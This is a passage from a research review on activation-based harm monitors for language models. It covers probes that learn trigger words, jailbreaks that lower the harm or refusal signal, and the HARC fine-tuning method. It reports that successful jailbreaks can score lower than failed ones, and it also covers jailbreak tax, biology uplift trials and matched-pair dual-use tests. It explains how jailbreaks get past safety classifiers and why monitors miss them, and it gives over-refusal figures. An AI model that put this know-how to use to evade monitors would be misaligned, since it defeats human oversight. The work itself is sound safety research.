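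The comparison with refusal also depends on the mix of requests. The models refused only about 5% of the persuasively framed harmful requests, and most activation readers caught more, up to 26% at the instruction position. The models refused 65% of the harmful requests altered only by slang, misspellings and similar changes, which was more than most readers caught at the instruction position. An operator worried mainly about persuasion could therefore benefit from a harm signal even if it does no better than refusal overall.

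### Trigger words and sentence patterns

Earlier work showed that a probe can look accurate without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activation in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. When training and test requests came from the same datasets, accuracy was at least 98%. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, the probes caught 0% to 43%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on the familiar datasets, so doing well on them required little understanding of harm.

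Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. That rose to 83% to 100% when the researchers rephrased the same content to remove the typical sentence pattern. The probes also relied on individual words, misclassifying as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

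This shows what the probes learned from their training data, not what the activations contain. The training sets contrasted harmful questions with general-purpose instructions, so a probe could separate them by sentence pattern alone. A catch rate near zero may also mean only that the scores fell below the old threshold while their ranking stayed the same.

The tests on reworded requests partly avoid both problems, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and the larger training sets included many harmless requests that sound harmful. The linear probe improved with this data but Latent Guard barely did, so some of the weakness comes from how a monitor reads the activations. However, the probe performed only about as well as sentence embeddings, which suggests that better training data doesn't reveal a much deeper judgment of harm.

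### Catching more by reading the decision

Moving Latent Guard to the reply position, with nothing else changed, raised the share of harmful requests it caught from 23% to 44%, compared with 32% for refusal. Each figure is a separate median across models, and the typical gain over refusal within a single model was smaller, about 7 percentage points.

Mishra and colleagues argue that this gain comes from reading the model's own decision. Readers built as refusal directions caught about as much, 40% to 45%. More labelled examples of harm should also improve a reader of judgment, but they made a linear probe at the reply position worse. It beat refusal by 8 points with 100 examples of each kind and fell 2.5 points behind with 2,000, while its Π dropped from 0.25 to 0.12. Across all 38 readers, those with a Π of 0.25 or more had median gains of 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or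 less gained at most 3. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25.

One harmless request, for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay, shows the difference between the positions. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the instruction position, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the reply position, matching the model's mistaken refusal.

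A copy of the decision can catch more than the decision itself because a score is graded. It can be high on a request that the model nearly refused. At the median rates, the reader missed 6% of the 32% of harmful requests that the models refused and caught 18% of the 68% that they answered:

0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06 ≈ 0.10

However, many of those "answers" did not really comply. The experimenters counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies that contained no such phrase, all to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help, or refused in other words. The audit didn't focus on the replies that the reader flagged. The researchers examined 12 of those, and three or four complied outright. So part of the gain is probably real, but how much is unknown.

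Llama Guard 3 caught 40% without using the models' activations, so a monitor can be independent of a model's decision and still beat its refusals. The study tested only fairly simple readers at two positions, so it remains open whether a better reader could do the same from activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a monitor that follows the harm signal from layer to layer. This monitor beat every guard model tested at detecting jailbreaks, with an F1 score of 98.4 against 96.9. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends heavily on which harmless prompts a benchmark includes, and the result isn't directly comparable with the test on reworded requests.

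### Do jailbreaks suppress the harm signal?

A harm monitor is most useful if jailbreaks affect only refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, while the harm signal stayed high for some jailbreaks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) instead reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of harmfulness.

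In a 2024 preprint of that work, Ball and colleagues tested 24 kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna 13B. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless versions that kept most of the wording. The activation at the end of a plain harmful request had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with this direction. The similarity was much lower for most of the effective jailbreaks. But two kinds that garbled the spelling had a negative similarity and succeeded less than 20% of the time, perhaps because Vicuna often failed to understand the text. Two others succeeded even though the similarity stayed fairly high. Low similarity to the harmfulness direction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak to work.

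The two groups may also have measured different things. When Ball and colleagues tracked the signal token by token, they counted template tokens as part of the end of the instruction, which is where Zhao and colleagues find refusal represented. Some of the reported drop in harmfulness could therefore be a drop in refusal.

Jailbreaks also seem to work in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds in Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal high, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Rewriting the request lowered the harm signal, as Ball and colleagues describe, and disguising it as code lowered both. The model complied with the rewritten requests even though the refusal signal was still high, so this signal doesn't determine refusal by itself. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* also points to several mechanisms.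 It reports that probes trained to predict the success of 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made with 35 methods, generalized only within families of methods.

A harm signal that stays high during a jailbreak may not be specific to harm. Mishra and colleagues set a probe's threshold using ordinary harmless requests and found that it flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the models had answered. It also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests, although the models refused only 4.5% of them. The probe may have been reacting partly to unusual wording, which the harmful and harmless requests shared.

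### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

Chua and colleagues also looked for the harm signal in the reply, averaging activations over its first 32 tokens. With the persona and rewriting jailbreaks, the signal was about as strong as in other harmful replies. With code, it was weaker but still stronger than in harmless replies. This fits the earlier findings on shallow refusal.

The harmfulness and refusal directions were distinct within replies in all five model families tested (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma). At the prompt, the separation varied by family and layer. It was weakest in Mistral and Qwen, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers but nearly perpendicular in late ones. Even within replies, the directions were not always independent. At a late layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, they had a cosine of 0.69, an angle of 46°.

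HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method that tries to make the two signals rise together. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the instruction position and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the reply position and the refusal direction. For each harmful training request, the model incurs a penalty of

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

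which is zero only if both cosines reach a target m. For harmless requests, the penalty is zero only if neither cosine is positive. Similar penalties apply within the reply. Training also includes examples of refusals, and a term that keeps the model's predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones.

The table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary training on the same examples. Average jailbreak success covers four kinds of jailbreak, including code. General ability is the mean score on five benchmarks.

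| Model | Training | Average jailbreak success | Code jailbreak success | Over-refusal on XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
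| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 71.7% |

HARC made both models harder to jailbreak without the rise in over-refusal that ordinary training caused on XSTest. It helped least against code jailbreaks, where the original models' activations had little component along either direction for the training to strengthen. In Llama-3.1-70B, code jailbreaks succeeded 24% of the time after training, down from 69%, while the other three kinds succeeded less than 1% of the time. Chua and colleagues did not test jailbreaks designed to defeat HARC. Someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

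These results show that the two directions are useful targets for training, but they don't establish whether one of them represents harmfulness itself. The penalty adds a separate term for each direction, so the method might work even if both directions only controlled refusal, in different ways.

Coupling also has a drawback for monitoring. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers and later layers. A monitor that reads the harm signal there would presumably be less independent of the model's decision to refuse. Developers may therefore have to choose between using the harm signal to strengthen refusal and keeping it as a separate check.

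## Does a higher internal harm score mean more actual harm?

A harm signal that is independent of refusal could show that a request is harmful even when the model is about to answer it. The signal measures harmful intent, meaning that the request, as worded, asks for something harmful. Actual harm also depends on whether the model gives a harmful reply, whether that reply is correct and usable, and whether someone acts on it successfully. For example, a model asked how to make a poison may refuse or give wrong instructions. Even if the instructions are right, the reader may lack the skill, the materials or the wish to follow them.

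Developers usually validate a harm score by checking that it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This doesn't establish that the score also rises with the later links in the chain, and for successful jailbreaks it can fall instead.

### Successful jailbreaks can score lower

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) tested whether a score validated on intent also predicts which jailbreaks work. The study used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain version and a version reworded with a jailbreak wrapper. Both kinds of request got wrappers, so the presence of a wrapper didn't indicate whether a request was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered every version, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether each reply was harmful.

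To compute the score, the researchers inserted three trained vectors near the start of each prompt and measured how strongly the last token attended to them. A small classifier turned these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The vectors stay in the same place when the request changes, so a change in the score can't come from measuring at a different position. The model wrote its replies without the inserted vectors.

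After rewording, 27% of harmful requests got a harmful reply, up from 5%. Rewording also lowered the score's AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803. The reported effects imply that it raised the average score of harmless requests by about 0.03 and lowered that of harmful ones by about 0.22, even though the harmful ones got harmful replies more often.

Among the 100 reworded harmful requests, the 27 that got a harmful reply mostly scored lower than the 73 that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.220 for success (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343). The plain harmful requests showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.128, so the rewording can't be the only cause, although only five of the plain requests succeeded.

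A harm score can easily rank harmful requests above harmless ones, yet rank the harmful requests that succeed below those that fail. Suppose a model computes a harm score for each request and refuses anything above 0.65. Four harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.3 and 0.2. The AUROC for intent is 1, because every harmful request outscores every harmless one. But the only harmful request the model answers is the one that scored 0.6, so the AUROC for success among the harmful requests is 0. Any monitor that reads some of the information the model uses to decide whether to refuse will tend to have this problem.

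Luo and colleagues propose a somewhat different explanation, that rewording weakens the features used to compute the score and separately changes whatever controls compliance. Their experiments don't settle which explanation is right. One result from Llama Guard 3, which doesn't use the other model's activations, fits the simpler account. Its judgments of the prompts predicted success with an AUROC of 0.507, which is about chance rather than reversed.

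The reversal was not universal. It was stronger in a Qwen model (AUROC 0.078, with only ten successes) and unclear in Mistral (0.470), which complied with about two thirds of the harmful requests even without a wrapper. With seven stronger kinds of jailbreak on Llama, the AUROC for success ranged from 0.19 to 0.48. Using a second judge's labels, two of the seven were slightly above 0.5. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that automated judges define success differently, and no human checked these labels. In the main experiment, the AUROC was still 0.220 with the second judge's labels, which included only 14 successes instead of 27.

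### What the reversal does to a filter

A filter built on this score blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. Luo and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and the actual rate was 5.7%. For a stricter version, they aimed for 10% and got 11.1%. The table shows how many of the 100 reworded harmful requests each version let through.

| Filter | Failed jailbreaks let through | Successful jailbreaks let through | Success rate among those let through |
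|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 27 | 27% |
| 5% setting | 42 | 23 | 35% |
| 10% setting | 14 | 19 | 58% |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocked 42.5% of the jailbreaks that would have failed anyway and only 14.8% of those that would have worked. Most of the requests it blocked were ones the model was going to refuse.

The filter reduced the number of harmful replies from 27 to 23, although the last column might suggest that it made things worse. Blocking 5.7% of prompts at random would have stopped one or two of the 27, so the filter stopped about 2.6 times as many as chance would. Successful jailbreaks had low scores compared with other harmful requests, but they still crossed the threshold more often than harmless requests did.

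Correcting the reversed ranking would not eliminate all the leakage. At the 5% setting, Luo and colleagues attribute about half of the leakage to harmful requests that the score missed even in their plain form, 23% to the general drop in scores after rewording, and 24% to the reversed ranking. At the 10% setting, the reversed ranking accounts for 53%.

### Training on outcomes instead

Luo and colleagues trained a readout of the same internal measurements on whether each jailbreak had worked, and it predicted success on unseen requests with an AUROC of 0.930. A filter based on this readout that let through as many requests as the 5% filter would have allowed about four harmful replies instead of 23.

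The readout performed worse on less familiar jailbreaks. Its AUROC was 0.875 on a type of wrapper absent from its training data, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreak prompts. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.651 on WildJailbreak, so the advantage from looking inside the model was fairly small. This fits the earlier finding that probes trained on jailbreak success generalise only within families of methods.

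A score is also hard to interpret as a probability. On WildJailbreak, the original score still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.850. But the average gap between the score and the actual share of harmful requests was 0.366, up from 0.045 on familiar data. A request that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to be harmful than one that scores 0.6, but neither score is the probability that the request has harmful intent or would lead to harm.

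### The same prompt in seven models

An outcome readout also needs new labels for each model, because different models fail on different prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. An automated judge checked whether each reply complied with a malicious request. It classified 1,535 of the 41,944 replies (3.66%) as harmful, although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious.

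The prompt labels and reply labels agreed on only 50.46% of pairs. This low agreement follows almost entirely from the two base rates, so it doesn't show that the prompt labels are useless. If 53% of prompts are malicious and 3.66% of replies are harmful, agreement can't exceed about 50.7%, even if every harmful reply answers a malicious prompt. The observed figure implies that only about 50 of the 1,535 harmful replies went to prompts labelled benign. Nearly all harmful replies therefore answered prompts labelled malicious, though the great majority of those prompts got harmless replies.

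The labels also mixed two meanings of "malicious". Only 520 of the roughly 3,200 malicious prompts came from a collection of plainly harmful instructions. The rest were prompt injections, which are texts written to override a model's existing instructions, and many of them contain no dangerous request. The gap between intent and outcome would probably be smaller for a set of only harmful requests.

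This problem doesn't affect comparisons between the models, since all seven received the same prompts. Of these prompts, 509 got a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. Larger models weren't consistently safer, and the largest Gemma model had the highest rate of harmful replies, 6.2%. A score computed from the prompt alone is the same for all seven models, so it can't accurately predict what each will do.

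Safety classifiers detected harm much better when they were given the reply as well as the prompt. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers and compared them by AUPRC, the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.036 here. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.885 with the reply and 0.052 without it, but that gap exaggerates the difference because its training had always included the reply. The other four scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the reply.

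Most of that gain came early. The classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance with only the first 30% of the reply, which makes sense if the opening largely determines the rest. A monitor could therefore stop many harmful replies partway through. It would still be classifying replies by whether the model complied, and people disagree about that in some cases. Two people who labelled the same 1,050 replies marked 161 and 103 of them as harmful.

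### Jailbroken answers are often wrong

A model that complies with a harmful request might write a confident set of instructions that don't work, and most judges lack the expertise to tell. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing jailbreaks on harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway.

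They also tested an unmodified Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safety training, but kept the arithmetic the same. To rule out odd wording as a cause of errors, they used only problems that the model could solve when reworded with harmless oddities such as unicorns.

The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy lost among the questions that the jailbroken model answers:

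tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

In mathematics, the tax was as high as 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school problems, but only about 8% under one jailbreak, a tax of 91%. Several other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the tax comes from the jailbreak, and a model that has learned to refuse a topic doesn't necessarily get worse at it. With Claude, some methods got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

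Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak gets an answer and its "jailbreak tax", the proportion of the model's accuracy that is lost. Ranking jailbreaks by success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order of danger. Suppose a model is normally right 94% of the time. A jailbreak that gets an answer 99% of the time with a 90% tax produces a correct answer to about 9% of questions, while one that gets an answer 20% of the time with no tax does so for about 19%. The study also found that the tax wasn't lower for larger models or consistently higher for harder problems.

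*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports similar variation in a more capable model, Claude Opus 4, which was Anthropic's strongest in mid-2025. The paper describes tests of two jailbreaks that disguised both the request and the reply to get past safety classifiers. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first jailbreak and 49% with the second. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first jailbreak and about half with the second.

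These losses offer some protection, but developers can't count on it. Cunningham and colleagues consider the variation worrying because it suggests that attackers can find new methods with smaller losses. The tests also used mathematics and exam questions as stand-ins, so the losses on real dangerous instructions could be larger or smaller.

### Many steps make success steep

Most harmful projects take more than one correct answer. If a project has n steps that all have to work, and each works independently with probability p, the whole project succeeds with probability

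P = pⁿ

If a project has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the project succeeds with probability pⁿ. This is a smooth function of p, but its slope is n·pⁿ⁻¹, which for ten steps is about 0.02 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.99. Raising the reliability of each of the ten steps from 50% to 60% raises the project's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%, a change that few experiments could detect. Raising it from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from 35% to 90%.

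The same arithmetic applies to a jailbreak tax. In a ten-step task, a tax of only 9% per step lowers the reliability of each step from 99% to 90% and cuts the chance of finishing by more than half. Conversely, a modest improvement in a model's answers could make a large difference to someone already close to succeeding.

Noticing mistakes matters as much as avoiding them. If each step works 90% of the time and the person can recognise a failure and retry once, the step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The ten-step project then succeeds about 90% of the time. Whether someone can recognise a failure depends on their training and equipment, and a monitor reading the conversation may have little information about either.

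*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) shows a gap between handling individual steps and planning whole tasks in current models. The benchmark tests whether models can plan complete procedures in ordinary molecular biology. They could handle many of the individual operations, but the best system, GPT-6 Astra, produced a passing plan only 27.0% of the time. Missing basic knowledge rarely caused the failures. Many were near misses that an experienced biologist would have caught with a routine check.

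GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 planning tasks at least once in ten attempts. A user who could recognise a good plan would therefore get much more out of the model than one would expect from the 27.0%. A novice might be unable to tell which of the ten plans were good.

### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

Several trials have measured uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using a model. The largest gains are in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison.

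The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, equipment and materials, and the evidence that models help with it is much weaker.

The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, without safety classifiers. Participants worked on their own on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

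On the main measure, completion of the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI moderately reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

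Completion was too rare to conclude much more from the trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Partial progress was more informative. On 21 of 22 steps within four of the tasks, the completion rate was higher for people with AI than for those without it. One would expect steady gains in the early steps before task completion rates rise, but these gains don't show that those rates will rise.

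One reason for the low completion rate was bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the group with AI. They found that for one of the tasks, only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, 12 of whom succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those.

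Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 succeeded, so with better advice the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, instead of 21%. Those 29 may have been more careful, though, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. If it had, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have succeeded, twice the actual number. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and cope better with poorly written questions.

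One weak step can hide a lot of progress on the others. Suppose a project needs all ten of its steps to succeed, and nine work 99% of the time but the tenth only 20%. The project succeeds 18% of the time. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise that only to 20%, while bringing the tenth up to 99% would raise it to 90%. A trial of older models that found little uplift is therefore weak evidence about newer ones, especially if the older models failed at a step that newer ones get right.

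Other laboratory trials are smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, randomly assigned ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to work with or without AI, five in each group. Three people with AI completed a three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. Five of the six failures happened on the second day, so the result largely reflects one difficult stage. Staff also helped people who were stuck. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic, which found no evidence of uplift.

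The UK's AI Security Institute has reached a less reassuring conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks in the institute's internal studies. The factor of five applies only to planning, so it is not an estimate of how much more often people would succeed in practice.

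Developers still use planning trials to judge new models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 people had five hours to plan how to produce a dangerous virus, half using Reflection's model and half using a competitor's. Reflection notes that the trial doesn't measure laboratory skill or show whether the plans would work, and its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Comparing two models can show whether a release adds to the existing risk, but not how large that risk already is.

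Nearly all these laboratory results concern novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the same reply would be more dangerous when given to a biology student than to a complete beginner, even though any score computed from its text would be identical.

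### From the laboratory to the world

According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate effects outside the trial setting. In the eight-week trial, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which made their work easier than a real attempt. But they could work only in fixed sessions and without outside help, while a determined person might have much longer.

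Even a large uplift in the laboratory need not produce an equally large increase in harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future version of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This is a judgment, since the experiment can't be run. The increase could plausibly be smaller than fivefold because some outbreaks would come from accidents or from experts who don't need the help, and because few people who could make a dangerous virus would want to.

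## Can a monitor tell harmful from legitimate uses of the same knowledge?

Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Toxicologists learn much of what a poisoner would want to know, and security researchers study the same software flaws that criminals exploit. Such knowledge is a hard case for any monitor that relies on similar inputs being similarly dangerous, because identical or nearly identical requests for it can deserve opposite answers.

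### One text, two right answers

In *The Entanglement Wall*, the independent researcher Dominik Schwarz writes the problem as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text of the request, I is the sender's intent, and C is the context, such as the sender's role, authorisation and target. H is the label, harmful or harmless, that a safety policy should give the request. The formula only lists what the label depends on and is not a model to fit to data.

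Suppose two people send a model the same piece of malware and ask how the malware avoids detection. One is cleaning up after an attack on her employer, and the other wants to reuse the program. T is the same in both cases, but I, C and the right answer differ.

A monitor that reads only the text must give two identical requests the same score, so if one is harmful and the other legitimate, it is wrong about one of them. Harmfulness here is not a function of the text, so no Lipschitz constant L can describe it. The inputs are a distance of 0 apart and their labels differ by 1, which would require 1 ≤ L · 0. Reading activations doesn't help, since the model computes them from the same text. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because a monitor that blocks this text 30% of the time blocks 30% of both the harmful and the legitimate senders. This limit does not depend on undecidability and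 would remain even with unlimited computing power.

### Testing probes on matched pairs

The texts usually differ a little, because people say what they want done. Schwarz tested whether probes detect this difference, using 450 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one by hand. A request counted as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm, not merely because it contained dangerous vocabulary.

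The probes came from much broader data. For each of five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Schwarz computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions. To score a request, Schwarz took the highest value of each activation coordinate over all the tokens and projected the resulting vector onto that direction. Schwarz set each model's threshold so that about 95% of another 100 harmful requests scored above it, then applied the direction and threshold unchanged to the matched pairs.

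The table gives the results for the main set of 70 pairs. The broad test used 320 new harmful requests and the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
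| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes looked almost perfect on the broad test. On the matched pairs, the same thresholds still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, and the Llama probe let through only one request.

Testing on XSTest would not have revealed this, because the same thresholds blocked at most 3 of its 250 prompts. Many of those prompts only sound alarming, whereas the legitimate requests in the matched pairs are about dangerous material and scored much higher. A developer who measured false positives only on XSTest would have expected to block about 1% of harmless requests, but these thresholds would have blocked most of the harmless requests from people who work on dangerous subjects.

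The other three sets of pairs gave similar results. AUROC fell by between 0.165 and 0.344, and the thresholds caught 84% to 100% of harmful requests while blocking 47% to 100% of legitimate ones.

Schwarz uses the name "Entanglement Wall" for a combination of four results, with criteria fixed in advance. A probe must rank requests almost perfectly on broad data, lose more than 0.10 of AUROC on matched pairs, usually score the harmful request in a pair above its partner, and still make many errors when its threshold is refitted to matched data. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, the Llama probe and both Mistral probes met all the criteria. The two Qwen probes met only some.

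None of the five models is recent, and two (Llama and the smaller Qwen) are community versions altered to weaken refusal. The drop in AUROC appeared in both altered and unaltered models. It was smallest in the two largest models, but the five differ in too many other ways to tell whether size is the reason.

### Good ranking, no usable threshold

The probes put the harmful request above its partner in 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs, which sounds much better than the blocking figures. The cause resembles the shifting scores in *ObserverBench*, with topics in place of formats, as four invented scores show:

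| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 8 | 6 |
| Poison | 5 | 3 |

The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but a threshold of 4 blocks the malware analyst, and a threshold of 7 misses the poisoner. A threshold of 5.5 does both. The AUROC is only 0.75 because the poisoner's score of 5 is below the analyst's 6.

In this example, changing the topic from poison to malware adds 3 to the score, while making the request harmful adds only 2, so the score depends more on the topic than on harmfulness. We could correct for this if each request came with its counterpart on the same topic, but a monitor gets one request at a time. It can't distinguish a legitimate request that scores 6 because of its topic from a harmful request on a lower-scoring topic that also scores 6.

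Choosing better thresholds helped only partly. Schwarz refitted the thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of legitimate requests blocked was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other kinds of probe, trained on the same 200 broad examples, mostly blocked fewer legitimate requests but missed more harmful ones. At their own thresholds, logistic regression, a curved classifier and a small neural network blocked 0% to 21% of the legitimate requests and caught 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

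When asked which of two requests would be more harmful to fulfil, the larger Qwen model answered correctly 98% of the time on 151 pairs, while its probe ordered 87% of the pairs correctly. This suggests that the probe missed something the model could use, but it doesn't show that the model would make a good monitor, because comparing two requests is easier than judging one.

The probe was also sensitive to formatting. Obvious changes to spacing and punctuation didn't change the accuracy of the model's choices, but about a third of the harmful requests that had scored above the probe's threshold now scored below it. This may be partly because the probe read only the first 64 tokens, and the changes made every request longer than that.

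### What better training data can fix

The activations do distinguish harmful from legitimate uses, at least for these pairs. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 across the three models, and the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. Classifiers trained on the main set also reached an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. So the original probes failed largely because of their training data, in which the topic alone could separate most of the harmful requests from the everyday ones. The earlier probes that learned sentence patterns instead of harm had a similar problem.

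Classifiers that use only text, not activations, have the same problem, which supports this explanation. Two classifiers that only count words or short strings of characters were trained on the broad data and had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test. On the matched pairs they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than guessing and worse than any of the probes.

But the text-only classifiers also recovered when they were trained on matched pairs, reaching about 0.95. Simple word counts could separate most of the requests, so the wording must have revealed a lot about which ones were harmful. An automated judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels but rated the two requests in a pair as having the same form only 72% of the time. One person selected all the pairs from drafts by language models, and a classifier may have learned patterns specific to that process. Requests from real users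 won't necessarily have those patterns, so the AUROC of 0.98 to 0.995 is probably higher than it would be on real traffic.

A more realistic approach is to train on broader data that includes legitimate work on dangerous subjects, without using the test pairs. Schwarz did this with about 3,000 reviewed requests in 43 categories. The best method also gave less weight to directions in which requests of the same kind vary a lot, such as the topic in the toy example. It ordered all 70 pairs correctly, with an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974.

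The thresholds for this method and a similar one transferred less well. On held-out data from the new training collection, they caught 95% of harmful requests and blocked one of 479 harmless ones. On the main set of matched pairs, they caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests but blocked 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On the other sets, they caught 56% to 91% and blocked 5% to 14%. That is a large improvement over blocking nearly everything, but Schwarz changed the data, input format and method together, and picked these two methods partly because they had already ranked the matched pairs well.

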